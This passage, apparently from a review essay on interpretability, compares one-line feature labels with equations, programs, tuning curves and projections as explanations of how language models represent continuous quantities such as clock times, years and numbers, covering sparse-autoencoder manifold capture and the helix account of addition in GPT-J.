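# Equations, Code and Plots as Explanations of Continuous Representations in Neural Networks

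## What is being explained, and four alternatives to a one-line label

Interpretability research tries to describe what a neural network computes between its input and its output, in terms that a person can follow and test. Researchers usually describe a part of a network with a short English phrase, such as "plural nouns", which suits properties that a text either has or lacks. But networks also represent quantities, such as dates, numbers and clock times. A phrase names the quantity but leaves out how the network arranges its values. Researchers have therefore tried equations, short programs, plots of how strongly a network part responds to each value, and low-dimensional pictures of the network's internal states. Whether people can use these explanations is a separate question from how accurately they match the network.

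### Activations, features and curves

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is called the token's activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, say the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that rotating the whole space,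 along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Any single number in the list therefore has no special meaning, so researchers look instead for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of all the numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a working assumption in much of the field, each feature has one direction, and an activation is a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Networks appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and are hard to separate. The usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines an autoencoder as a network trained to make its output identical to its input. An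 SAE reconstructs activations using only a few entries at a time from a large learned dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form, which in simplified notation turns an activation h into a much longer code z = f(Eh + b), most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation as g(Dz + b′). Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and each entry of z is the strength of one feature.

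This picture fits features such as floppy ears or the Eiffel Tower, both examples from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. A date is different because knowing that a text mentions one doesn't tell us which date it is. Modell and colleagues therefore define a feature more broadly, as a set of possible values with a distance between them. For days of the year, the distance between x and y is the smaller of |x − y| and 365 − |x − y|, which puts 31 December next to 1 January. As the value changes, the activation traces a curve or surface called a representation manifold. In vectors that an OpenAI model computes to summarise short texts, Modell and colleagues found colour names arranged around a loop in order of hue. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they found the years 1900 to 1999 along a bending curve,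 with a rank correlation above 0.99 between calendar order and position on the curve. Other groups have reported numbers along a helix and weekdays around a circle, though Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the weekday circle is continuous.

### The one-line label

Automated labelling began with neurons, the single units inside a layer. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of a neuron from text on which it was active. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that some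 neurons might behave in ways too complex for a short description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the method to SAE features. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. The format has changed little since. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prompts a Gemini model for a description of at most 20 words. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, produce longer explanations, but still in prose. One copy of a model turns an activation into a passage of English, and a second copy turns the passage back into an activation.

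Short labels are vague even when experts write them. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand. The labels averaged 2.98 words, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. McCann calculates that someone who knows a feature's label is still about as uncertain which feature it is as if they were choosing among seven equally likely ones. A label can therefore be accurate without identifying a particular feature. Short labels lose further information when a feature represents a quantity, as a small example shows.

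### The hour of the day in five formats

Take an invented network that reads sentences such as "The train leaves at 16:15" and represents the hour on a circle.

**The label.** An explainer model (a language model used to explain part of another network) would probably write "time of day". This is correct, but it would be equally correct for a network that stores the hours along a straight line from 0 to 24, with 23:00 and 1:00 near opposite ends, or for one that scatters them in no order.

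**The equation.** A parametric equation gives the activation as a function of the quantity:

x(t) = c + 3cos(2πt/24)u + 3sin(2πt/24)v

Here t is the hour, c is the centre of the circle, and u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The circle has radius 3. Midnight is at c + 3u, 6:00 at c + 3v and noon at c − 3u. Two times that are d hours apart, counting the shorter way round, are separated by a straight-line distance of 6 sin(πd/24). So 23:00 and 1:00 are about 1.55 apart, while 1:00 and 13:00 are 6 apart, the full width of the circle. The label "time of day" includes none of this, but the distances help predict mistakes. If a disturbance shifts the activation for 23:00, the network is far more likely to treat the hour as 1:00 than as 13:00. The equation also covers times that nobody measured, such as 3:17. However, it is a little less compact than it looks, because c, u and v are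 each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that no one will read. It also takes t as given, so it doesn't explain how the network gets from a sentence to an hour.

**The program.** A program explanation starts from the input itself. With the three vectors stored and the usual libraries loaded, five lines of Python are enough:

```python
def activation(text):
    hour, minute = re.search(r"(\d+):(\d\d)", text).groups()
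    t = int(hour) + int(minute) / 60
    angle = 2 * pi * t / 24
    return c + 3 * cos(angle) * u + 3 * sin(angle) * v
```

For the train at 16:15, the code returns c − 1.33u − 2.69v. Anyone can run it on ten thousand sentences and compare the results with the real activations. Its limits are also easy to find. It crashes on "a quarter past four", and it uses the first clock time if a sentence contains two. An experimenter can then test whether the network behaves the same way, which is harder to do with a phrase.

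**The tuning curve.** A tuning curve plots the average activation of one feature against the value of the quantity. Suppose an SAE trained on this network has a feature whose direction points from the centre of the circle towards 15:00, and which stays at zero until the activation has moved far enough that way. Its curve is flat at zero through the night and morning, begins to rise at 11:00, peaks at 1.5 at 15:00 and is back to zero by 19:00. The plot shows the width and gradual slope of the response, which a label like "afternoon times" would omit. This curve alone is not enough to recover the hour, because its height is 1.10 at both 13:00 and 17:00, but a family of overlapping curves with different peaks would be. An explainer that labelled each feature in the family separately might well write "time of day" for all of them.

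A **projection** plots the activations in two or three chosen dimensions. Plotted along u and v, the 24 full hours form a ring of evenly spaced dots, and readers can see that 23:00 and 1:00 are close without any trigonometry. But the picture depends on the choice of dimensions. Plotted along u and a direction perpendicular to both u and v, the ring collapses into a line segment, and 6:00 and 18:00 fall on the same dot. Modell and colleagues warn that two-dimensional plots in earlier work hid bends in a third dimension.

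Real networks are similar to this one but messier. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models sentences such as "Lucy naps at 16:15" and compared seven candidate shapes, including lines, clusters and circles. Their distance formula for a circle is the one above with a radius of 1. The circle fitted clock times best in each of four instruction-tuned models, with scores between 1.13 and 1.25 (higher means less error). For calendar dates, the circle scored between 2.21 and 2.86 in the same models, so the clock circle is considerably rougher. The circle was clear at the token that ends the clock time, but the method found no orderly shape at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer a question about the times. The paper suggests that the two clock times in each prompt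 may interfere with each other there.

### Fidelity, readability and four checks

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, measured on inputs not used to make the explanation. Research papers mostly use the term "faithfulness". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that they tend either to define it informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or to equate it with a particular test.

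Readability is how well a person can use an explanation to predict or reason about the network. It differs from plausibility, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes as agreement with human intuition. The label "time of day" is highly plausible, but someone who has only that label cannot work out whether the network would more readily confuse 23:00 with 1:00 or with 19:00. A reader can see from the projection that the answer is 1:00, which is about half as far from 23:00 as 19:00 is, and can calculate the same answer from the equation.

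Prose is easy to read, but it can be ambiguous, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows. One of the GPT-4 labels they examined, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the labels in the OpenAI dataset contained the vague phrase "related to". They concluded that a programming language might be a better medium, since its expressions have exact meanings.

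Researchers check fidelity in four main ways, which are given here from weakest to strongest.

**Fit on the data used.** This test measures how well the explanation matches the activations it was derived from. It is easy to pass. A curve with a free coefficient for every hour will pass through 24 average activations perfectly, even if the network has put the hours in random order.

**Fit on held-out data.** One could fit the circle to the even hours and check whether it predicts the odd ones. Tiblias and colleagues score every shape on held-out data and confirm that shuffled labels give a poor fit. Prose labels can be tested in the same way. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models wrote labels from one set of articles, and each then used the other's labels to predict when features would be active in a second set. The choice of test inputs can greatly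 change the result. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the OpenAI labels with scores of at least 0.8 on new sentences, choosing some because the label predicted activity and others because the neuron was in fact active. Only 64% of the predicted activations occurred, and the labels predicted only half of the actual ones. The original score used ten text excerpts per neuron, too few to reveal that a label is somewhat too broad.

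An explanation can fit held-out data well even if the network does not use what it describes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, reports a test on a language model with random weights. Using the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences, a simple classifier could tell positive from negative reviews with some success, even on sentences outside its training set. The paper recommends repeating any analysis on a randomised copy of the network. This guards against crediting training with structure that was there from the start, but it does not distinguish information that is merely present from information that later layers use.

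**Intervention.** The experimenter changes an activation and observes the output to find out what the network uses. In the invented case, this could mean feeding in a sentence about 9:00, moving the activation from x(9) to x(15), and checking whether the network answers as it would for 15:00. Asiaee (2026) surveys the established versions in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. One is the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with the value the network computes for a different input. Huang and colleagues used it to test the OpenAI labels. They illustrate the logic with the prompt "The year after 2023 is": if a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it takes when the year is 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Their actual tasks covered unit conversion, number comparison, verb tense and the capitals of countries. On most of them, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels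 did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Tiblias and colleagues ran a cruder test with a better outcome. Adding noise to the few dimensions that held a fitted shape lowered a Llama model's accuracy on three date and time tasks, while adding noise to an equally small random set of dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that those dimensions matter, but weaker evidence for the particular shape, since noise would do damage whether the hours lay on a circle or on a line.

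Interventions can also mislead. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. An intervention may also push the activation to a point that never occurs in normal operation, where the network's behaviour is a poor guide to how it usually works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore accepts only the kinds of intervention that occurred during training.

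**Replacement.** The most demanding check is to replace the output of part of the network with the explanation's output and measure how much of the original performance remains. Suppose the invented network also shifts the activation by half a unit along a third perpendicular direction, w, one way before noon and the other way after. The circle equation ignores w and still accounts for 97% of the squared distance of the activations from their centre. Moving the activation around the circle and checking the hour the network gives would reveal no error. But if a later layer relies on w alone to choose between "a.m." and "p.m.", replacing the activation with x(t) reduces those answers to chance. Replacement exposes such omissions because the rest of the network has to run on the explanation alone. The experimenter should also try a constant, such as c, and see how much worse it does, because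 a part that barely affects the output can be replaced with almost anything. A successful result applies only to the kinds of input tested.

Different kinds of evidence on the four formats address different questions. Mathematical arguments can establish that a label must lose the shape, given certain assumptions about how a network stores a quantity, but only measurements on trained networks can support those assumptions. Experiments that fit equations, or replace parts of a network with programs or formulas, test fidelity, and how much they prove depends on which of the checks they include. Observational work with tuning curves and projections is better at suggesting a mechanism than at confirming one. Tests of how well language models write these explanations measure whether anyone could produce them for millions of features, as has already been done with labels. Readability has to be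 tested with human readers, because a person may not understand an explanation that a language model can use to predict activations.

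## Theory: why one label per feature loses the shape

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 examines what gives representation manifolds their shapes, what distances along them mean, and what happens to them when an SAE splits activations into single directions for labelling.

### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and they add two assumptions about how a network represents it. They separate the feature's contribution from the rest of the activation and scale it to length 1. The first assumption, continuous correspondence, is that every value has its own point and a small change in value moves the point only slightly. An interval of values therefore becomes an open curve, and a cycle of values becomes a closed loop. The curve may bend and stretch, but it cannot break or cross itself.

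The second assumption is that, for values close to each other, the cosine similarity s of their vectors (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Two vectors of length 1 are √(2 − 2s) apart. For small d, s is roughly 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) times d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the main theorem, that the length of any path along the manifold is a fixed multiple of the length of the matching path through the values. If the invented clock circle is scaled to radius 1 around the origin, the multiple is π/12 per hour. Twelve hours then correspond to an arc of length π, although its ends are only 2 apart in a straight line.

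Only parts of this are testable. No finite sample can establish continuity, and the first assumption barely constrains weekdays, since any seven distinct points satisfy it. The order of the values is easy to check, and it was almost perfect for twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small. The theorem also predicts that distance along the manifold is proportional to distance between values. Modell and colleagues estimated distance along the manifold by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route. The correlation between the two distances was 0.97 for dates of the year, but colours gave weaker support for the prediction.

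For the years, distances along the curve did not match calendar distances, because the curve was stretched towards the end of the century. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale the gap between 1998 and 1999 is nearly six times the gap between 1900 and 1901. I would not read too much into the 0.99, because they chose the scale after the first one had failed, and some rescaling will fit any open curve. It is more informative that such a short formula is enough. The label "years of the twentieth century" would be the same on either scale.

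For the text embeddings, distances matched only after Modell and colleagues projected the vectors onto a few dimensions. When distances are estimated through links between neighbours, a single false link can create a shortcut that ruins the estimate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids these links by fitting a smooth manifold and measuring along it in 150 small steps.

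Modell and colleagues also suggest that a network may bend a curve more than its topology requires so that later layers, which read activations through linear maps, can compute more functions of the value z. A simple arc is enough to recover z, but a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions can let those layers compute any polynomial in z up to order p.

### Why text would produce curves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the curves to the training text. Its proofs concern word embeddings, older models that learn one fixed vector per word from how often words appear near each other. The proofs assume that the association between two months (how much more often than chance they appear together) depends only on the interval between them. Under this assumption, each row in a table of these associations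 is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, and word embeddings learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

If the association also falls off exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by a constant σ, the theory gives an explicit equation. Let x run from −1 to 1 around the year. Up to a common factor, the coordinates of a month are

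a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

where aₙ approaches √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)) as the number of values grows. The first pair is a circle, and the faster waves bend it out of its plane. With σ = 1, the second pair has about half the radius of the first, and the plain circle accounts for only 59% of the squared distance from the centre. Someone who plots two dimensions and writes down a circle has found the largest term of a longer formula. Years follow a similar equation for an open curve, with frequencies that are not whole multiples of one another.

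The predicted shapes match those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a large language model. Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months (excluding May, which has other meanings) around a circle in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and enough such words fix each month's position. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words did not restore the circle.

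Related theories derive similar shapes in other ways. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives a sphere for objects in the night sky. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) starts from next-word probabilities and predicts that the similarity of two weekdays' output vectors depends mainly on the number of days between them. None of this is a proof for a full language model, whose activations change with context.

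The two main theories also disagree in places. Karkada and colleagues' assumption implies that neighbouring years are equally far apart throughout the century, but Modell and colleagues found that recent years are farther apart in GPT-2. The exponential form, taken literally, also breaks Modell and colleagues' second assumption. It makes similarity fall in proportion to distance instead of squared distance, so each halving of the spacing between sampled values lengthens the measured path by a factor of √2, and the length grows without limit. Keeping only the first few waves restores a smooth curve of finite length. This may be why the distances in the text embeddings made sense only after projection.

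### Capture, tiling and dilution

Curved representations are hard to label because the usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, represents each feature as a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points, each on a different manifold, with only a few manifolds in use for any one input. For "The train leaves at 16:15 on Tuesday", the sum would include one point on an hour manifold and another on a weekday manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues offer the sum as a working model and do not claim that real networks follow it exactly.

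A circle has one coordinate but needs a flat space of two dimensions to contain it. Let k be the number of dimensions that a manifold needs in this sense. An SAE captures the manifold to precision ε if there is one fixed group S of at most k dictionary directions such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the directions Dᵢ in S and zᵢ(x) is the strength of each. The strengths vary from point to point, but the group stays the same. For the clock circle, the vectors u and v would do, with strengths that follow a cosine and a sine.

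Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly the space the manifold needs. Any two directions in the dictionary must overlap little, with a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a shape that needs four dimensions. And the SAE must reconstruct the manifold with little error. The first condition assumes much of what we would like to find out. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search procedure, which may use negative strengths, while ordinary SAEs allow only positive ones.

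If an SAE doesn't capture the manifold with a compact group of features, it can tile it, using different directions for different stretches. One clock feature might be active only in the early hours of the morning and another only around breakfast time. In the most clear-cut case, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, few of these features are ever active together. In dilution, several redundant features are active at every point, the active set changes gradually along the curve, and the total number of features is far larger than k.

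To see when each regime occurs, they built data with known answers. They placed 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points on four of them, with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with 512 directions on two million such sums and varied how many directions an SAE could use per input, from 3 to 25. Then they checked how well a few directions could rebuild each manifold's contribution. Capture was best at about four directions per input. It was worse with fewer directions, where shattering occurred, and with more, where dilution occurred. The optimum is a little odd because four circles alone need eight directions at once, so even the best of these SAEs cannot have captured most of the sums in full.

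They found dilution in a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five kinds of SAE on activations from layer 19 and examined manifolds for quantities such as temperature, age and years. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added features, well past the number of dimensions the manifold needed. In the years manifold, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The combined activity of all these features preserves the shape, but no single feature contains it.

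The training objective can encourage an SAE to divide one manifold among many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on a plain circle and found that the training loss kept falling as dozens of features divided the circle into ever shorter arcs. An SAE may therefore use its features on a common manifold instead of on rarer properties. In the paper's model, the frequency of the i-th most common property is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of properties found grows only as the number of features to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many features find five times as many properties. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found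 only 3 million properties. An explainer model would then label the same curve many times, while other properties received no label.

Real SAEs may not reach this extreme. When Michaud and colleagues varied the strength of the represented property as well as its position on the manifold, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. They also found few near-duplicate directions in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2, but they leave open which case applies in practice.

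### Labelling a group instead of a direction

A label for a single direction can go wrong in two ways. Under tiling, the explainer gets texts from one stretch of the curve and writes something like "mid-afternoon times", which is accurate for the feature but leaves out the circle. Under capture, the label can describe something that does not exist. A feature along u is most active at midnight, so an explainer would probably write "midnight", as if the network had a separate concept of midnight. But u is an arbitrary axis of the plane, and another SAE could use axes turned by 45 degrees, whose features would seem to be about 3:00 and 9:00. Bhalla and colleagues argue this from the geometry and did not score any labels. They did find that directions matched poorly across SAEs, although the features agreed closely when compared only on inputs from a given manifold.

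In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend treating features as single directions. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, an SAE with a suitable sparsity setting should recover the most common directions, and a larger SAE should recover the same ones plus some rarer ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. This is strong evidence that many features are stable. But the proof assumes that features active together can have any combination of strengths. That assumption fails on a circle, where one coordinate nearly determines the other. They also tested recovery against known properties, but used word prefixes, places and species, which suit separate labels better than hours do.

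If the manifold is the thing to explain, someone has to find the features that belong to it. Comparing the directions themselves is unreliable, because features that share a manifold may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together. They reduce each feature to sᵢ = +1 when active and −1 when inactive, then fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

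exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between features i and j after accounting for all the others, so two features that are linked only through a third need not be coupled. Couplings within a manifold are positive under capture, because the features are active together, and negative under shattering, because when one feature is active the others tend not to be. The method groups features by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign.

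On Llama, the Ising model recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels for them. It also found a group that no one had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. The Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity did better than other ways of grouping features, but this comparison used only nine features from three manifolds. Real SAEs show dilution, which mixes positive and negative couplings and blurs the groups, so Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround.

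A follow-up, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), builds the groups in from the start by training dictionaries whose basic units are blocks of directions. On artificial sums of manifolds, a single block explained 93 to 97% of the variance of a manifold's contribution, against about 53% for an ordinary SAE, so a block is the right unit for an explainer to describe.

### What a correct equation leaves open

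An equation keeps the shape, but different equations can describe the same shape using different coordinates. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) treats a model's coordinates on a manifold as one smooth parameterisation, and any smooth, reversible relabelling gives another. A formula for GPT-2's representation of years can use either the calendar year or log(2019 − year) and pass through exactly the same points. One version may be much shorter, but that alone does not show that the network computes with it.

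The axes are also a matter of choice. Fel and colleagues point out that rotating the directions within a block and adjusting the strengths to compensate leaves the activation unchanged. In the clock equation, turning u and v by 15 degrees has the same effect as starting the clock an hour later. More generally, any reversible linear change of basis, with the vectors changed to match, makes the circle's formula look different. Two explainer models could therefore submit different formulas and both be right, so a grader should compare the activations the formulas predict.

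An equation gives the typical activation for 15:00, but real activations for 15:00 scatter around it because the sentences differ in other ways. A reader needs to know the size of this noise to tell whether a bend the equation misses is large enough to matter.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a formula plus the number needed to correct its errors, so it measures size and error on one scale. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this idea to SAEs, treating them as a way to compress activations into explanations that one person could send to another. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an SAE explanation is by the number of bits needed to describe its feature strengths.

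Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the texts, the centre c and the vectors u and v of the clock network, and the sender wants to transmit the two coordinates of each activation in the plane of the circle. Halving the typical error saves one bit per coordinate. With only the label "time of day", the typical error is about 2.15 in each coordinate. A circle needs two constants, a radius and a starting angle, which take 32 bits at 16 bits each. If the circle reduces the typical error to 0.33, it saves 5.4 bits per activation, so the savings exceed its length after six activations. A table with a separate average position for each of the 24 hours takes 768 bits. If the table reduces the error further, to 0.30, it saves another 0.28 bits per activation and gives a shorter total description than the circle only after about 2,700 activations. A longer, more faithful explanation therefore shortens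 the total description only if there are enough activations to explain. These counts leave out u and v, which take 32,000 bits at 1,000 numbers each, and any format used to rebuild full activations has to include them or something equivalent.

Fel and colleagues made this kind of comparison on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Blocks described its activations in fewer bits than single directions did, and the typical concept took up two to four dimensions. This result favours short equations over long lists of separately labelled features, at least for storing what the network represents. But bits do not measure reading effort, and some readers may find a table of 24 positions easier to use than a formula with two cosines.

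## Experiments that fit equations to activations

To replace a label with an equation, a researcher has to choose a formula, estimate its constants from activations and test whether the network uses what the formula describes. Most of this work concerns whole numbers. Arithmetic problems have definite answers, and several groups have studied the same few models and reached different conclusions.

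### A helix for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models add two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 possible problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B solved 98.0%. They did most of the detailed work on GPT-J because its neurons are simpler to analyse.

They began with GPT-J's activations for single numbers. Between 0 and 99, the direction along which the activations vary most tracks the number in roughly a straight line. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, also showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers and so follows the units digit, while a wave with period 2 separates odd from even. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because that wave was large and partly because people count in tens.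 Their formula for the activation of a number a is

h(a) = C·B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

This is a "generalised helix", in which four circles, one for each period, share a straight axis. With only one period, it would be an ordinary helix.

B(a) is easy to compute by hand. For a = 23 and a period of 10, the wave has made 2.3 turns, which leaves 0.3 of a turn, or 108°. The cosine is −0.309 and the sine is 0.951. Doing the same for the other periods gives

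B(23) = [23, −1, 0, −0.809, −0.588, −0.309, 0.951, 0.125, 0.992].

For 33, the middle six entries stay the same, because the two numbers differ by 10, which is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10. Only the first entry and the last two change, to 33, −0.482 and 0.876.

The formula looks short because the letter C stands for a large matrix. C has 4,096 rows, one for each dimension of GPT-J's activations, and 9 columns. That makes 36,864 entries, and each layer needs its own C. (One column has no effect, since the sine with period 2 is zero for all whole numbers.) A table of one layer's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 would have 409,600 entries, about eleven times as many as C. B(a) is the part of the equation that a person can understand, and it shows how numbers are related to each other but not where they lie in the activation space.

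Kantamneni and Tegmark found C by reducing the activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and then fitting the coefficients by linear regression. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the first number cannot depend on the second, and each layer provides only 100 distinct points. With so few points, the comparison with other formulas matters more than the fit itself.

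They made that comparison by activation patching, a form of interchange intervention. They ran GPT-J on a problem such as 57 + 45, replaced the activation at 57 with the formula's prediction for 23, and measured how much the logit of 68, the answer to 23 + 45, rose. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. They did the same with the real activation for 23 and three alternatives: the circles without the straight line, the first nine PCA components of the real activation, and a ninth-degree polynomial. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

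| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

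For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation, against 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. It also beats nine PCA components, even though those come from the number's real activation. The circles alone reach 82%, so the straight line adds little. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix reaches only 66%, well behind PCA, and for division it does no better than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, but that its representation of numbers probably has further structure that other tasks need.

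Several controls support the result for addition. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. The researchers also fitted a period-100 helix to all the numbers that do not end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, ..., 93 fell on it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

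### From two helices to a sum

If a network represents numbers as points on circles, it can add them by adding their angles. For example, to add 23 and 48 on the circle with period 10, it adds 108° and 288°. The total is 396°, which is one full turn plus 36°, the position of the digit 1. On the circle with period 100, 82.8° and 172.8° add up to 255.6°, the position of 71. The network needs no separate step for carrying the ten. Interpretability researchers call this the Clock algorithm, and had earlier found it in tiny networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

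Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers in four steps. The model first represents each number as a helix at that number's token. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then copy both helices to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. In layers 14 to 18, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons in each layer, build a helix for the sum. Finally, the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

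The evidence for these steps comes from more patching. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the effect of all of them. Eleven of the twenty mainly move the helices for a and b, five output the helix for the sum, and four do some of both. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b reproduces the final token's effect better than 27 PCA components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark also wrote an equation for the input to each important neuron, as a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs to about 1% of the neurons with these equations and held the rest at their averages, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it has with the real inputs.

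Kantamneni and Tegmark have equations for what goes into the addition in GPT-J and what comes out, but not for the addition itself. A network could add angles with identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, but they could not find this calculation in GPT-J. In Llama, the helix for the sum explained less at the final token, and they think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm.

The formula does help explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. The numbers 61, 71 and 81 share their positions on the three smaller circles, so only the period-100 circle and the line can separate them. Someone who had only the label "numbers" would more likely guess that GPT-J is usually off by one. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carrying caused these errors instead, and found that errors of −10 were no more common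 when the units digits summed to 10 or more.

### Rival accounts of arithmetic

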